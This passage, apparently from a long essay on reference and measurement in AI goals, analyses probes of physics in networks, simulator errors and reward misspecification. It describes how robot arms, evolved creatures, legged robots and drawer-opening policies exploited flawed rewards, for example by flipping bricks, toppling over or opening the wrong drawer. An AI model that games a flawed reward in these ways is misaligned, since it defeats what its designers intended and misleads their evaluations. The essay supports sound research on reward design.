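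The contrast is easy to overstate, however, because both networks receive the planet's position as input, and the force can be calculated from it. Every orbit in these data has the same star, and the units are chosen so that the force on a planet of unit mass is $1/r^2$. The ellipse-fitting network therefore has enough information to calculate the force, which is all the natural latent theorem could guarantee, but it lacks a variable that already holds the result. An engineer could add the calculation herself, but the goal would then depend on her physics and would not improve as the network's model of physics improved.

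The variable that the probe found in the short-memory network could be called force, acceleration or $1/r^2$, because the planets' masses never vary and the three quantities always equal one another in the data. The ferry company's "speed" likewise fitted two quantities on a still lake. Planets of different masses would separate force from acceleration, and a rocket engine would separate both from $1/r^2$.

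### Motion in video models

Networks trained on ordinary video are much larger, and nobody designed their data to teach mechanics. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) makes a distinction that helps in judging what a probe finds in them. A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on data similar to the probe's training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works, without refitting, after someone changes the inputs to alter the quantity. It is steerable if shifting the activations along the probe's direction changes what the network does in the corresponding way.

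In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) tested three open video generators on simulated rolling, colliding and flying objects. Probes could read speed, momentum and the strength of gravity from the activations of all three. Gravity is a good test because no single frame shows it, so the network must have combined information from several frames.

The team then changed the background, the camera angle, or the shape or number of the objects, while keeping each probe's direction fixed. Two of the generators, Wan and CogVideoX, still had median scores of about 0.88 and 0.91. The median for the third, Open-Sora, fell from 0.84 to 0.30, although it had matched the others on most quantities in the original scenes. In all three, adding the probe's direction for rightward motion could make a ball roll right when it would otherwise have rolled left.

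The team got these scores after using ten videos from each new scene to reset the probe's scale and zero point. A goal such as "keep the ball below two metres per second" needs the scale as well as the direction, so it would require a similar calibration whenever the scene changed. The collision videos also had an ambiguity like the one between force and acceleration. Momentum and kinetic energy had a correlation of 0.85, so a probe fitted to one would partly measure the other.

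A readable quantity can also be spread over many variables. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found that one group of video networks represented direction of motion with 40 to 50 independent features. Changing one of these left the decoded direction more than 80° from its target, while changing all of them together brought it within half a degree. The features that separated possible from impossible events hardly overlapped with those for direction, so the networks did not seem to reuse one variable for both. Fear and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, found a simpler representation in Walrus, a network trained on physical simulations. Single directions in the network's activations controlled swirling and diffusion, and directions found in one physical system also worked in others. The training data probably explain some of the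 difference.

### Force that nobody can see

The evidence on force itself is less encouraging. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) fitted probes to 13 image, video and robot models, using recordings of people and robots handling objects with force sensors. For most of the models, the probes could detect when contact occurred, but not how hard the push or pull was. The best probe explained at most 17% of the variation in force during contact, so its typical error was about 91% of the error from guessing the average. A machine that relied on one of these models could detect that it was touching the glass, but could not distinguish a force of two newtons from one of twenty.

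An orbit reveals a planet's acceleration, but the path of a swinging door may not reveal the force on it, because friction is hard to see. A fridge door and a cupboard door can follow the same path under different forces. Additional robot training did not reliably help: of four models that had it, only one followed changes in force better than the model it was built from, and only on one of the two datasets. Fine-tuning a video model on measured forces did improve it, including on the other dataset. Fine-tuning can therefore supply a missing quantity, even though it damaged an existing one in the orbital network.

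### A quantity that is present but unused

A network can contain a quantity without using it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports that a probe can read a conserved quantity such as energy from a model whose predictions do not depend on it. Changing only the training objective made the same direction in the same representation affect the predictions. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for orbit-predicting transformers that used the same 7,000 bins as Vafa's. Training them to report angular momentum as well as position improved their forecasts, but models that reported a physical quantity more accurately did not always predict motion more accurately over long periods.

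A successful probe can show only a limited amount about reference. The probe gets its name from the person who labelled the examples. If she labelled them with measured speeds, "speed" refers to speed because of those measurements, and the probe's readings of it can be right or wrong. Its success shows that the network's activations carry information about speed under the test conditions, but not that the network has a goal about speed or that the probe would track speed rather than a closely correlated quantity under other conditions. Steering gives better evidence that the network uses the information, but steering a ball to the right would also succeed if the activation direction represented something that only correlates with rightward motion.

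### Do different networks converge?

If all good networks ended up representing the world in the same way, a designer who located a quantity in one model could find it again in the next. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge like this as they become more capable, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support from physical science. It compares 59 models, some of which take molecules as strings of text and others as atoms in three-dimensional space. Models of both types tended to place the same molecules close together. Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to the best model's. There were exceptions, including a model that was accurate on small molecules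 but had little in common with the other good models.

How much the networks share depends on the measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that much of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing only which samples are nearest neighbours in each network. Suppose one network places samples of water at 20, 21 and 40 °C at positions 20, 21 and 40 along a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. The distances between samples have the same order in both networks, so each sample has the same nearest neighbour. But a tolerance of two units around the middle sample excludes the hottest water in the first network and includes it in the second. Shi and colleagues conclude that it remains an open question whether networks also converge on the overall pattern of distances.

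Networks can also agree because they lack the same information, as Edamadaka and colleagues found when they tested models on structures unlike their training data. Nearly all the models performed badly, yet their representations became more alike overall. Regnault's comparison of thermometers had the same weakness. Fifty-nine networks trained on slow-moving bodies would probably agree very well about mass, but nothing in their training would have required them to separate proper mass from relativistic mass.

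## Rewards defined on simulated and measured quantities

Engineers who train robots usually write the reward with variables that a simulator or sensor already supplies, such as "height", "velocity" and "force". They seldom look for these quantities inside a network's activations. Such a variable has a value at every step, even when it no longer measures the quantity it is named after, so the engineer gets no warning.

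A simulated brick has a coordinate rather than a height in the ordinary sense. The engineer uses this coordinate to represent the height of a real brick that moved in the same way. As with any other goal, hers can be misspecified or its reference can fail. The program can also compute a wrong value for the right quantity, which is an error in the metrologists' sense.

### Bricks, towers and somersaults

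Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the team added smaller rewards for steps along the way. The arm received a fixed reward for grasping when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which the team assumed was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". During development, the arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead. The program mistakenly measured the brick's height from its underside, so an upturned brick counted as a grasped one. Raising the brick further did not increase this reward, although some retellings suggest that it grew with the height of the underside.

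The variable referred to the height of the underside, and the underside really was high enough. The team wanted a grasp and would say that they had named the wrong quantity, so this is misspecification. Measuring from the brick's lowest point would have ruled out the flip, though not a brick that the arm tossed into the air. (Some engineers now let a trained model judge images of the scene instead, but *CriticHack* (2026) documents failures of that approach too.)

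The same experiment also had a problem unrelated to reference. The arm sometimes held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have stopped earning the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects older cases from researchers who breed simulated creatures. A program scores each creature, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a uniform tower of height $H$ topples about its foot, its centre moves $H/2$ sideways, so a 20-metre tower averages 1 metre per second over the ten seconds without using any joints. Sims solved this by giving each creature time to fall before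 measuring its speed.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a tall tower that never moved. He then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. Some very tall creatures now did nearly ten times better. Each kicked the foot of a long pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

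Write $z_b(t)$ for the height of block $b$ at time $t$, and $b_0$ for the block that was lowest at the start. Krcah's second score was

$$\max_t \, z_{b_0}(t)$$

"The lowest block" can mean the block that was lowest at the start, or whichever block is lowest at the moment. These are the same block as long as the creature stays upright. Krcah's program used the phrase like one of Kripke's names, attached to a block at the start and still referring to it when it was on top. The other reading gives

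$$\max_t \, \min_b \, z_b(t)$$

A motionless tower scores nothing on this measure, and a somersaulting pole scores little because some part of it is always near the ground.

Sims would not have called toppling a way of walking, and Krcah would not have called a somersault a jump, so both goals were misspecified. "Jump as high as possible" could also have been a case of reference failure, because Krcah may never have decided whether to measure the height of the creature's centre of gravity or the space beneath its body. An athlete who tucks up her legs clears a higher bar without raising her centre of gravity any further. If one creature had the higher centre of gravity and another had more space beneath it, Krcah might have found that his instruction did not determine which had jumped higher.

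### Forward velocity outside the simulator

Real robots raise the same question about "forward". Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes, with a reward for forward velocity. When they measured velocity along the robot's own forward axis, the reward encouraged the robot to dive onto its head. If a robot tips nose-down by an angle $\theta$, the velocity along its own axis is

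$$v_{\text{axis}} = v_{\text{horizontal}} \cos\theta + v_{\text{down}} \sin\theta$$

At 60°, a robot that falls at 1 metre per second without moving horizontally scores 0.87 metres per second. The team corrected this by projecting the velocity onto the ground plane.

When the robot is level, the two velocities are equal, like the ferry's two speeds on a still lake. Someone told only to "maximise forward velocity" might not know which one to use once the robot tipped. Smith and colleagues knew, because they wanted the robot to walk. Their code was misspecified because it referred unambiguously to velocity along the robot's axis.

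The robot also had no outside camera to measure its speed, so it estimated its velocity from its accelerometer and leg movements. The estimate was systematically too low, which is ordinary measurement error. If such an estimate is 20% low, a robot walking at 0.5 metres per second appears to be walking at 0.4.

*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a similar problem for a two-legged robot that learns to score goals at football. "The ball's position" always refers to the position of a real ball, but the robot's estimate of it can be wrong while the ball is out of sight, and the error may corrupt the reward as well as the robot's decisions. The remedy was a learned estimate that the program corrects only when the robot can see the ball. With this estimate, the robot scored on every attempt after 30 minutes of practice, while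 a simpler policy with the same practice never scored.

### When the simulated physics breaks down

A simulator can also produce motion that no physical process would cause. Sims's program first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for typical motion but built up errors in fast motion. A mass on a spring shows why. If it oscillates with angular frequency $\omega$ and the time step is $\Delta t$, the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

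$$1 + (\omega \Delta t)^2$$

The true energy does not change, but with time steps of a hundredth of a second, a simulated mass that oscillates once per second gains about 50% more energy in one second. A mass that oscillates five times per second ends up with about 12,000 times its starting energy in the same period. Sims's swimmers gained spurious energy by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, and moved through the water at impossible speeds until he patched the program.

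Nick Cheney's simulated soft creatures evolved to gain free energy from collisions with the ground. To save computing time, his simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, and creatures with only a few cells evolved. During a long step, a creature's lowest cells could pass below the surface before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out hard enough to make the creature vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum creature size and changed how the program chose its time step.

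In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft on a carrier's deck. Solutions scored better if they put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once. They applied a force so enormous that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. (A 16-bit counter does the same with whole numbers. It can hold 65,535, but adding one more gives 0.)

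Feldt's overflow is an error, not a reference failure. The equations in his simulation gave a definite, enormous force, and the stored zero was wrong by that amount. A number format with a larger range, or an overflow check, would have prevented it.

Cheney's creature is harder to classify because the answer depends on which force we mean. The force the floor should have exerted when the creature landed is an ordinary contact force, and the program got it wrong. But the force a solid floor exerts on something already inside it has no correct value in physics, so a reward that depended on that force would use a term without a referent.

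### A can thrown out of its basket

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such stories from across machine learning, including one about hide-and-seek agents that exploited the way a physics engine handled contact. But a contact error can also spoil a result when nothing has learned to exploit it.

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues examined several benchmarks that compare robot-control models on simulated tasks. In one episode, the model LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. In a single four-millisecond physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

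The cause was a false overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall. Across 99 such events on this task, the physics engine, PhysX, typically recorded an overlap of about 21.5 mm. In the episodes the team traced, the can and the wall were typically 15 mm apart when the step began. PhysX then removed the full overlap in one four-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

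Zhou and colleagues traced the false overlap to one number. To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX examines triangles with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$, and treats a triangle as too thin to use if

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \leq 2^{-23}$$

The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so its unit is a length to the fourth power. The right side is a pure number taken from the precision of computer arithmetic, so the test's result depends on the unit of length. For a right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm, the left side is about $1.05 \times 10^{-7}$ in metres, just below the limit of $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, so PhysX rejected it. In centimetres, the left side is about 10.5 and the same triangle would pass. The programmers meant to exclude triangles that are too thin, but a limit without a unit does not define how thin is too thin.

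A later version of PhysX uses $2^{-46}$. With that limit, all 20 false overlaps that the team recomputed disappeared, and four real ones kept their depth. On five tasks with thin-walled containers or stacked bowls, LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

"Overlap" still had a referent here. The can and the wall were apart in the simulator's own geometry, so the recorded overlap was an error. The team also tested real overlaps by pushing the can 20 mm into the basket floor and measuring how fast it came out.

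| Physics engine and setting | Speed of the can (m/s) |
|---|---|
| PhysX, as the benchmark uses it | 4.20 |
| PhysX, with more solver iterations | 11.92 |
| PhysX, with separation limited to 1 m/s | 1.24 |
| PhysX, with separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo, default | 1.05 |
| Bullet, default | 1.02 |
| Bullet, with stronger correction | 10.22 |

No experiment could show which speed is right. A real can would dent, but these engines model it as perfectly rigid, and rigid bodies cannot occupy the same space. The speed depends on settings that programmers chose for stability and convenience. "The speed at which the can should leave the floor" therefore has several candidate values, and physics gives no basis for choosing between them, which is reference failure in the strict sense. Because no value is correct, the sensible repair is to keep objects from overlapping, as Cheney's team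 tried to do.

The errors also made the benchmark's scores ambiguous. On the same five tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained a contact error. The official scores put a rival model, HyVLA, ahead by 90.0% to 83.1%, but LingBot-VA leads by 98.0% to 95.6% if we exclude every episode with such an error. Replaying the recorded actions with a slower separation gives 91.0% for HyVLA and 87.3% for LingBot-VA. The benchmark's designers had assumed that the physics engine would make no errors, so "the model's success rate" left open how to count them. Repairing the engine removes most of the need to choose between these ways of scoring.

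The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, so the errors did not come from anything the models had learned. An engineer who used the benchmark's success check as a training reward would penalise some correct placements. Zhou and colleagues traced the cause only in RoboTwin, the benchmark with the can and basket. On two benchmarks that use MuJoCo, they found contact errors in 7 of 700 episodes.

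### Falls that a learned simulator did not predict

Some engineers now replace the physics engine with a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and commands. They train a policy on the motion it predicts. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published system of this kind for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, using the 200 seconds of simulated walking that the system's makers had released.

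In three of the rebuilt simulators, policies fell in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes. When Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics simulation, they fell in all 80 episodes. A policy from the system's makers fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that simulation, so its physics was not simply too harsh. The failed policies had also earned higher imagined rewards than a policy that was trained in the makers' own learned simulator and fell in 10% of episodes.

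A separate part of the system predicts when an episode ends, and Singh notes that during imagined motion its output determines what counts as a fall. The recording contains no falls, so the predictor's training examples all had the same label. Even when Singh supplied the true history of a robot that was about to fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall within a fifth of a second in at most 12% of cases. Training then pushed the policies towards motions unlike anything in the recording, where the simulators' mistakes favoured the policies.

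Everyone involved knew what a fall was, so the word "fall" in the designers' goal referred to falls. It is less clear that the predictor's output did, because Kripke's account of gold requires a sample, and this predictor never received a sample of falling. Singh also built a version with five prediction heads from the same fall-free recording. With one of its policies, this version predicted a fall in every imagined episode by about step 17, a third of a second in, whereas the first predictor almost never predicted one.

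The programmers' label for the output, "fall", referred to falls, just as "20 °C" on a thermostat has the referent its builders gave it. One could therefore reply that the predictions were simply false. But the label does not affect what the network computes, which is what the policy trains against, and nothing in the training tied the network's output to falls.

More data did not fix the problem. Singh generated six million more examples, including random motion and policies that often fell, and trained new simulators on them. In one of these, the makers' policy fell in 15.5% of imagined episodes, and in 26.6% after twice as much training. Singh traced part of the problem to two design mistakes and suggests training at full scale on data with falls and recoveries. The audit covers one robot with one gait, and a physics model that Singh built by hand.

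Singh's study also contains a plain misspecification. Singh first ranked nine simulators by the reward their policies earned in physics, and two whose policies stood still came third and fourth. Singh then introduced a walking score that compares the robot's velocity with the commanded one and gives no credit after a fall. The makers' policy scores 0.942 on it, and standing still scores 0.069.

### Values created by the way of measuring

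*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives examples in which the measuring procedure produced a misleading number. They all come from one simulated humanoid trained from one random starting point, so the study shows how such faults arise but not how common they are.

Bora wanted the robot to stand on one leg and lift the other foot. During training, the robot added random noise to its actions to explore, and a measure of foot height reached 61–69% of its target. When Bora removed the noise, the robot did not lift its foot at all. The noise had moved the ankle's target angle by around 40°, which tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass. The foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, just over half the robot's weight. More data would only have given a more precise estimate of the noise's effect.

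Bora fixed the measurement by testing the robot without noise and counting height only while the foot pressed on the ground with less than 1 newton. The noise-free test makes clear that the measurement is about the learned policy, and the force limit ensures that "height" means a lifted foot. The original height measure was accurate, since the foot's centre of mass had risen, but it was misspecified.

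Averaging hid a related failure. Bora's program made the leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average error across all joints and moments was below 0.25 radians. The logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07, although the lifting hip missed its target by 59°, or about 1.03 radians. If one joint in ten misses by that much for 30% of the movement, it adds only about 0.03 radians to the average:

$$\frac{1.03 \times 0.3}{10} \approx 0.03$$

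The robot passed every check while keeping both feet on the ground. The average error was well defined, but it was the wrong quantity for deciding whether the robot had learned to lift its leg. Bora recommends using the largest error among the joints that should move and checking whether the foot has left the ground.

In another test, Bora pushed a group of simulated robots to see how many fell. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side toppled 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side toppled only 50%. All the robots had started together and received the push after the same delay, so it caught them at the same point in their stride. With $\phi$ for the point in the stride, $\phi_0$ for the point at which the push arrived, and $P$ for the length of a stride, the test measured the left side of

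$$p(\text{fall} \mid \phi_0) \neq \frac{1}{P}\int_0^P p(\text{fall} \mid \phi)\, d\phi$$

while Bora wanted the average on the right. Testing more robots would not have helped, because they would all have been at $\phi_0$ too.

Bora then pushed each robot at a random moment within one second, which is longer than a stride. Averaged over four directions, 3% of walking robots fell after a push of 0.5 metres per second, 27% at 1.0, 35% at 1.5 and 47% at 2.0. The formula explains why the original results differed from the average, but not why robots did worse after the weaker push. That odd ordering disappeared when Bora randomised the timing, which is the best evidence that timing was responsible.

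"The chance that a push of 0.5 metres per second topples the robot" has a different value at each point in the stride, and an average over the whole stride. Reference fails until someone specifies the timing, just as it does for the length of a steel rod until someone specifies the temperature. Randomising the timing settles which value the test measures. The phrase "in any direction" caused a similar problem, although Bora's claim was clear and the error was in the program. The claim was supposed to cover every direction, but one of Bora's programs reported the strongest push that the robot survived in at least one direction. In another direction, 38% of the robots fell.

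### Which cases are reference failures

Bora uses the term "proxy divergence" for any case where a measure indicates success but the physical target is absent. The term covers faults that have quite different remedies, and the table separates these faults.

| Case | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped brick, toppling and somersaulting creatures, diving robot, foot on tiptoe | Misspecification | Name a different quantity |
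| Braking force stored as zero, false overlap, low estimate of speed | Error in the value | Improve the program or the sensor |
| Force on a body already inside another | Reference failure: no right value | Prevent the situation |
| Learned "fall" output with no falls in its training data | Reference failure in the network, though not in the designers' goal | Supply examples of falls |
| Fall rate after a push at an unstated point in the stride | Reference failure: many candidate values | State the timing |
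| Success rate when the physics engine makes mistakes | Reference failure: several candidate scores | Repair the engine, or state how to count the episodes |

Most of the well-known cases are examples of misspecification. The height of the brick's underside and the creatures' speed were definite quantities, and the designers could say at once that they had wanted something else. Two of the clearest reference failures come from tests of finished policies, where nobody was trying to maximise the number. The engineers had to decide what they meant to measure before a better simulator or a larger sample could help them measure it.

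## Goals given in words and judged from images

A simulator can measure how far a drawer has opened, but an ordinary kitchen drawer has no sensor. So many engineers write a robot's goal as a sentence, such as "open the middle drawer", and use a trained model to compute the reward from camera frames. These reward models are usually vision-language models, which are networks that take both images and text as input.

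When a person says "the middle drawer" in front of a cabinet with three drawers, the phrase refers to a specific drawer. But that doesn't determine what the reward model's score responds to, or what a robot trained on that score ends up pursuing.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model split a longer task into stages, and a reward model then scored the robot on each stage. Philosophers have not settled whether machine-written instructions refer to anything, so a goal written by a machine is less certain to refer than one written by a person.

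### Whether a language model's words refer

A language model trained only on text has never seen or touched a drawer. In *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that this does not show that its words refer to nothing. They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved the result. The ants' pattern isn't about anybody, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though he knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel.

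As in Kripke's causal theory, the difference is in the word's history. A language model trained on the same article gets "Peano" from the same source as Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for the model's word to refer. They leave open whether a language model belongs to the community in the way reference requires.

Ostertag (2025) replied in *Language Models and Externalism* that history alone cannot select a referent. It can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to Putnam's XYZ, which played no part in the word's history, but not why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, which was present whenever people used the word in front of a sample. This is the qua problem again, and deferring to chemists doesn't solve it, because chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

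Ostertag also doubts that language models intend to preserve a word's reference, which Kripke's chain of speakers requires. Mandelkern and Linzen had earlier thought that an implicit intention like a small child's might be enough, and they warned against holding machines to a higher standard than children.

The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* instead attributes reference to a system's designers. It argues that training doesn't continue any chain of speakers, because it uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. But a bank's automatic email to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer even though nobody at the bank had him in mind, and a thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature. People designed both systems to produce such statements, and the essay holds that they designed language models to do so too.

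This account seems to suit robots best, because engineers who use a model to write "open the middle drawer" want the words to have their ordinary English meaning. But the designer's intention only sets a standard that the system can meet or fail to meet. The externalist view has the same limit. If Luke can refer to Peano without being able to pick him out, a reward model's word could refer to the middle drawer even if the model scores the upper drawer just as highly.

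### How a reward model learns to score a task

Liang and colleagues trained their reward model, Robometer, on more than a million recordings, mostly of robots handling objects. For each frame it estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it has succeeded. In a successful recording of $T$ frames, the training target for progress at frame $t$ is

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

The "progress" score is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, so it keeps rising even if the robot pauses halfway. To make the score depend on the instruction, the team also paired recordings of different tasks and trained the model to give zero to the one that didn't match the instruction.

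In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) paired the same robot video with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets only partial credit, on a scale from 1 to 5, if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings. Their own larger model, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error at 0.67 points, compared with 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

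That modest gap went with a large difference in what a robot learned. A robot arm that started with a 5% success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel reached 50% with rewards from RoboReward-8B, 10% with rewards from Gemini, and 75% with rewards from a person.

Liang and colleagues found that a smaller version of RoboReward often gave its highest score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. Robometer had the same fault, although in one of their experiments training on it brought a robot to 85% success, compared with 55% for training on RoboReward.

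### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* describes a simulated robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. Both distances were measured from the simulator's state, which the reward model never receives.

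The robot's policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. The team trained it further, using Robometer's estimate from eight camera frames of whether the task had succeeded as the reward. Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

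RoboReward-8B produced a similar result, with 5.9 points more success and 11.6 points more wrong-object failures. This is weaker confirmation than a result from unrelated models would be, because both teams built their reward models from the Qwen3-VL family of vision-language models, and the two may share a weakness inherited from it.

### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the robot succeeds more often after training. The second check passed because the success rate rose. It rose less than it could have, but an engineer without the simulator's measurements would have had nothing to compare the increase with.

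For the first check, engineers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. On 512 attempts by the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. It was 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

The overall figure hides the problem because most failures were of another kind, in which the robot achieved very little. There were 352 of these and 72 wrong-object failures, so the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

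$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Robometer was good at recognising that nothing much had happened, and this made up 83% of the test.

### Predicting what training will amplify

The team explained the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises a reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then makes each possible execution $\tau$ more or less common according to its score:

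$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When training is gentle ($\beta$ is large), an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the executions it competes with. For the drawer, it competes with all executions. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so training should make both outcomes more common. The formula is only an approximation, because real training creates behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

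The team put the rule to a harder test with a second task, in which a simulated robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. The team predicted that training would amplify the error when a nearly red decoy was in that position, and stacks of the decoy rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no amplification for two other arrangements, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero in both.

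All nine predictions across both tasks held. The team made seven of them before training. For the other two, which covered the drawer studies that used Robometer's plain score, it applied the rule only after training. Using the rule requires someone to label which attempts in one batch involved the wrong object. A batch has 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run.

### What the score responded to

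The team tested whether Robometer distinguished between the drawers by keeping the images the same and changing only the instruction. The table gives the average scores for attempts by the starting policy and six trained ones.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
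| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The score collapsed for the cup, so Robometer did use the instruction. But it gave its highest scores for the bottom drawer, which the robot did not open in either column. The score seems to have depended on something like whether a drawer had opened, and little on which one. This may be because, in successful demonstrations in the training data, the robot always opens the drawer that the instruction names. Pairing an instruction with a recording of some other task does little to separate "a drawer opened" from "the named drawer opened".

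The designer's sentence had no such problem, since she could have said at once which drawer she meant. "Open" is slightly vague, and the team set the threshold at 54 mm in simulation and 60 mm on a real robot, but no threshold makes the upper drawer the middle one. In the terms used for the water authority's dam, this is misspecification, because the sentence referred to what she wanted but the reward used in its place measured something else.

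The policy worked from camera images and the robot's state, and the sentence affected it only through Robometer's scores. What the policy pursued could therefore differ from both what the sentence referred to and what Robometer scored. In the stacking task, the sentence referred to the bright red cube, Robometer's score depended partly on position, and the policy began by choosing a position. When the target stood in the position that Robometer scored higher, training raised success to more than 80% with no decoy stacks. The robot may have learned to stack the red cube, or to stack whatever stands in that position, and only swapping the cubes after training could distinguish the two.

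### The real robot and the repair

The team ran the simulation-trained drawer policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm with a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward. The starting policy acted on the wrong object in 8.3% of trials. That rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement. The 95% interval for the gap between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so its size is uncertain, but its direction matches the simulation.

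Their repair changes the images but keeps the same Robometer. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show a robot arm and a cabinet in which no drawer has moved. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training no longer amplified these failures, as the rule had predicted.

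| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong object, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Two simpler repairs failed. The first gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, but 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. The second subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but the difference ranked wrong-object failures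 above successes.

An engineer has to match the phrase "the middle drawer" to an object in the simulator, just as an engineer supplies the connection between word and object for a thermostat. Once the other objects are back in place, Robometer only has to recognise that a drawer is open, so it doesn't need to learn which drawer is the middle one. The method needs a simulator during training, and it would be hard to apply to an instruction such as "tidy the table", which doesn't name the objects that should move.

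### Judging contact and speed from images

A goal that mentions a physical quantity requires more than recognising the right object. *EgoContact* (2026) asked models where they would touch an object to carry out an action, and compared their answers with videos of people doing it. The models often missed the object entirely, and when they found it, they were still poor at placing the point of contact. Tristram and colleagues found that force is even harder.

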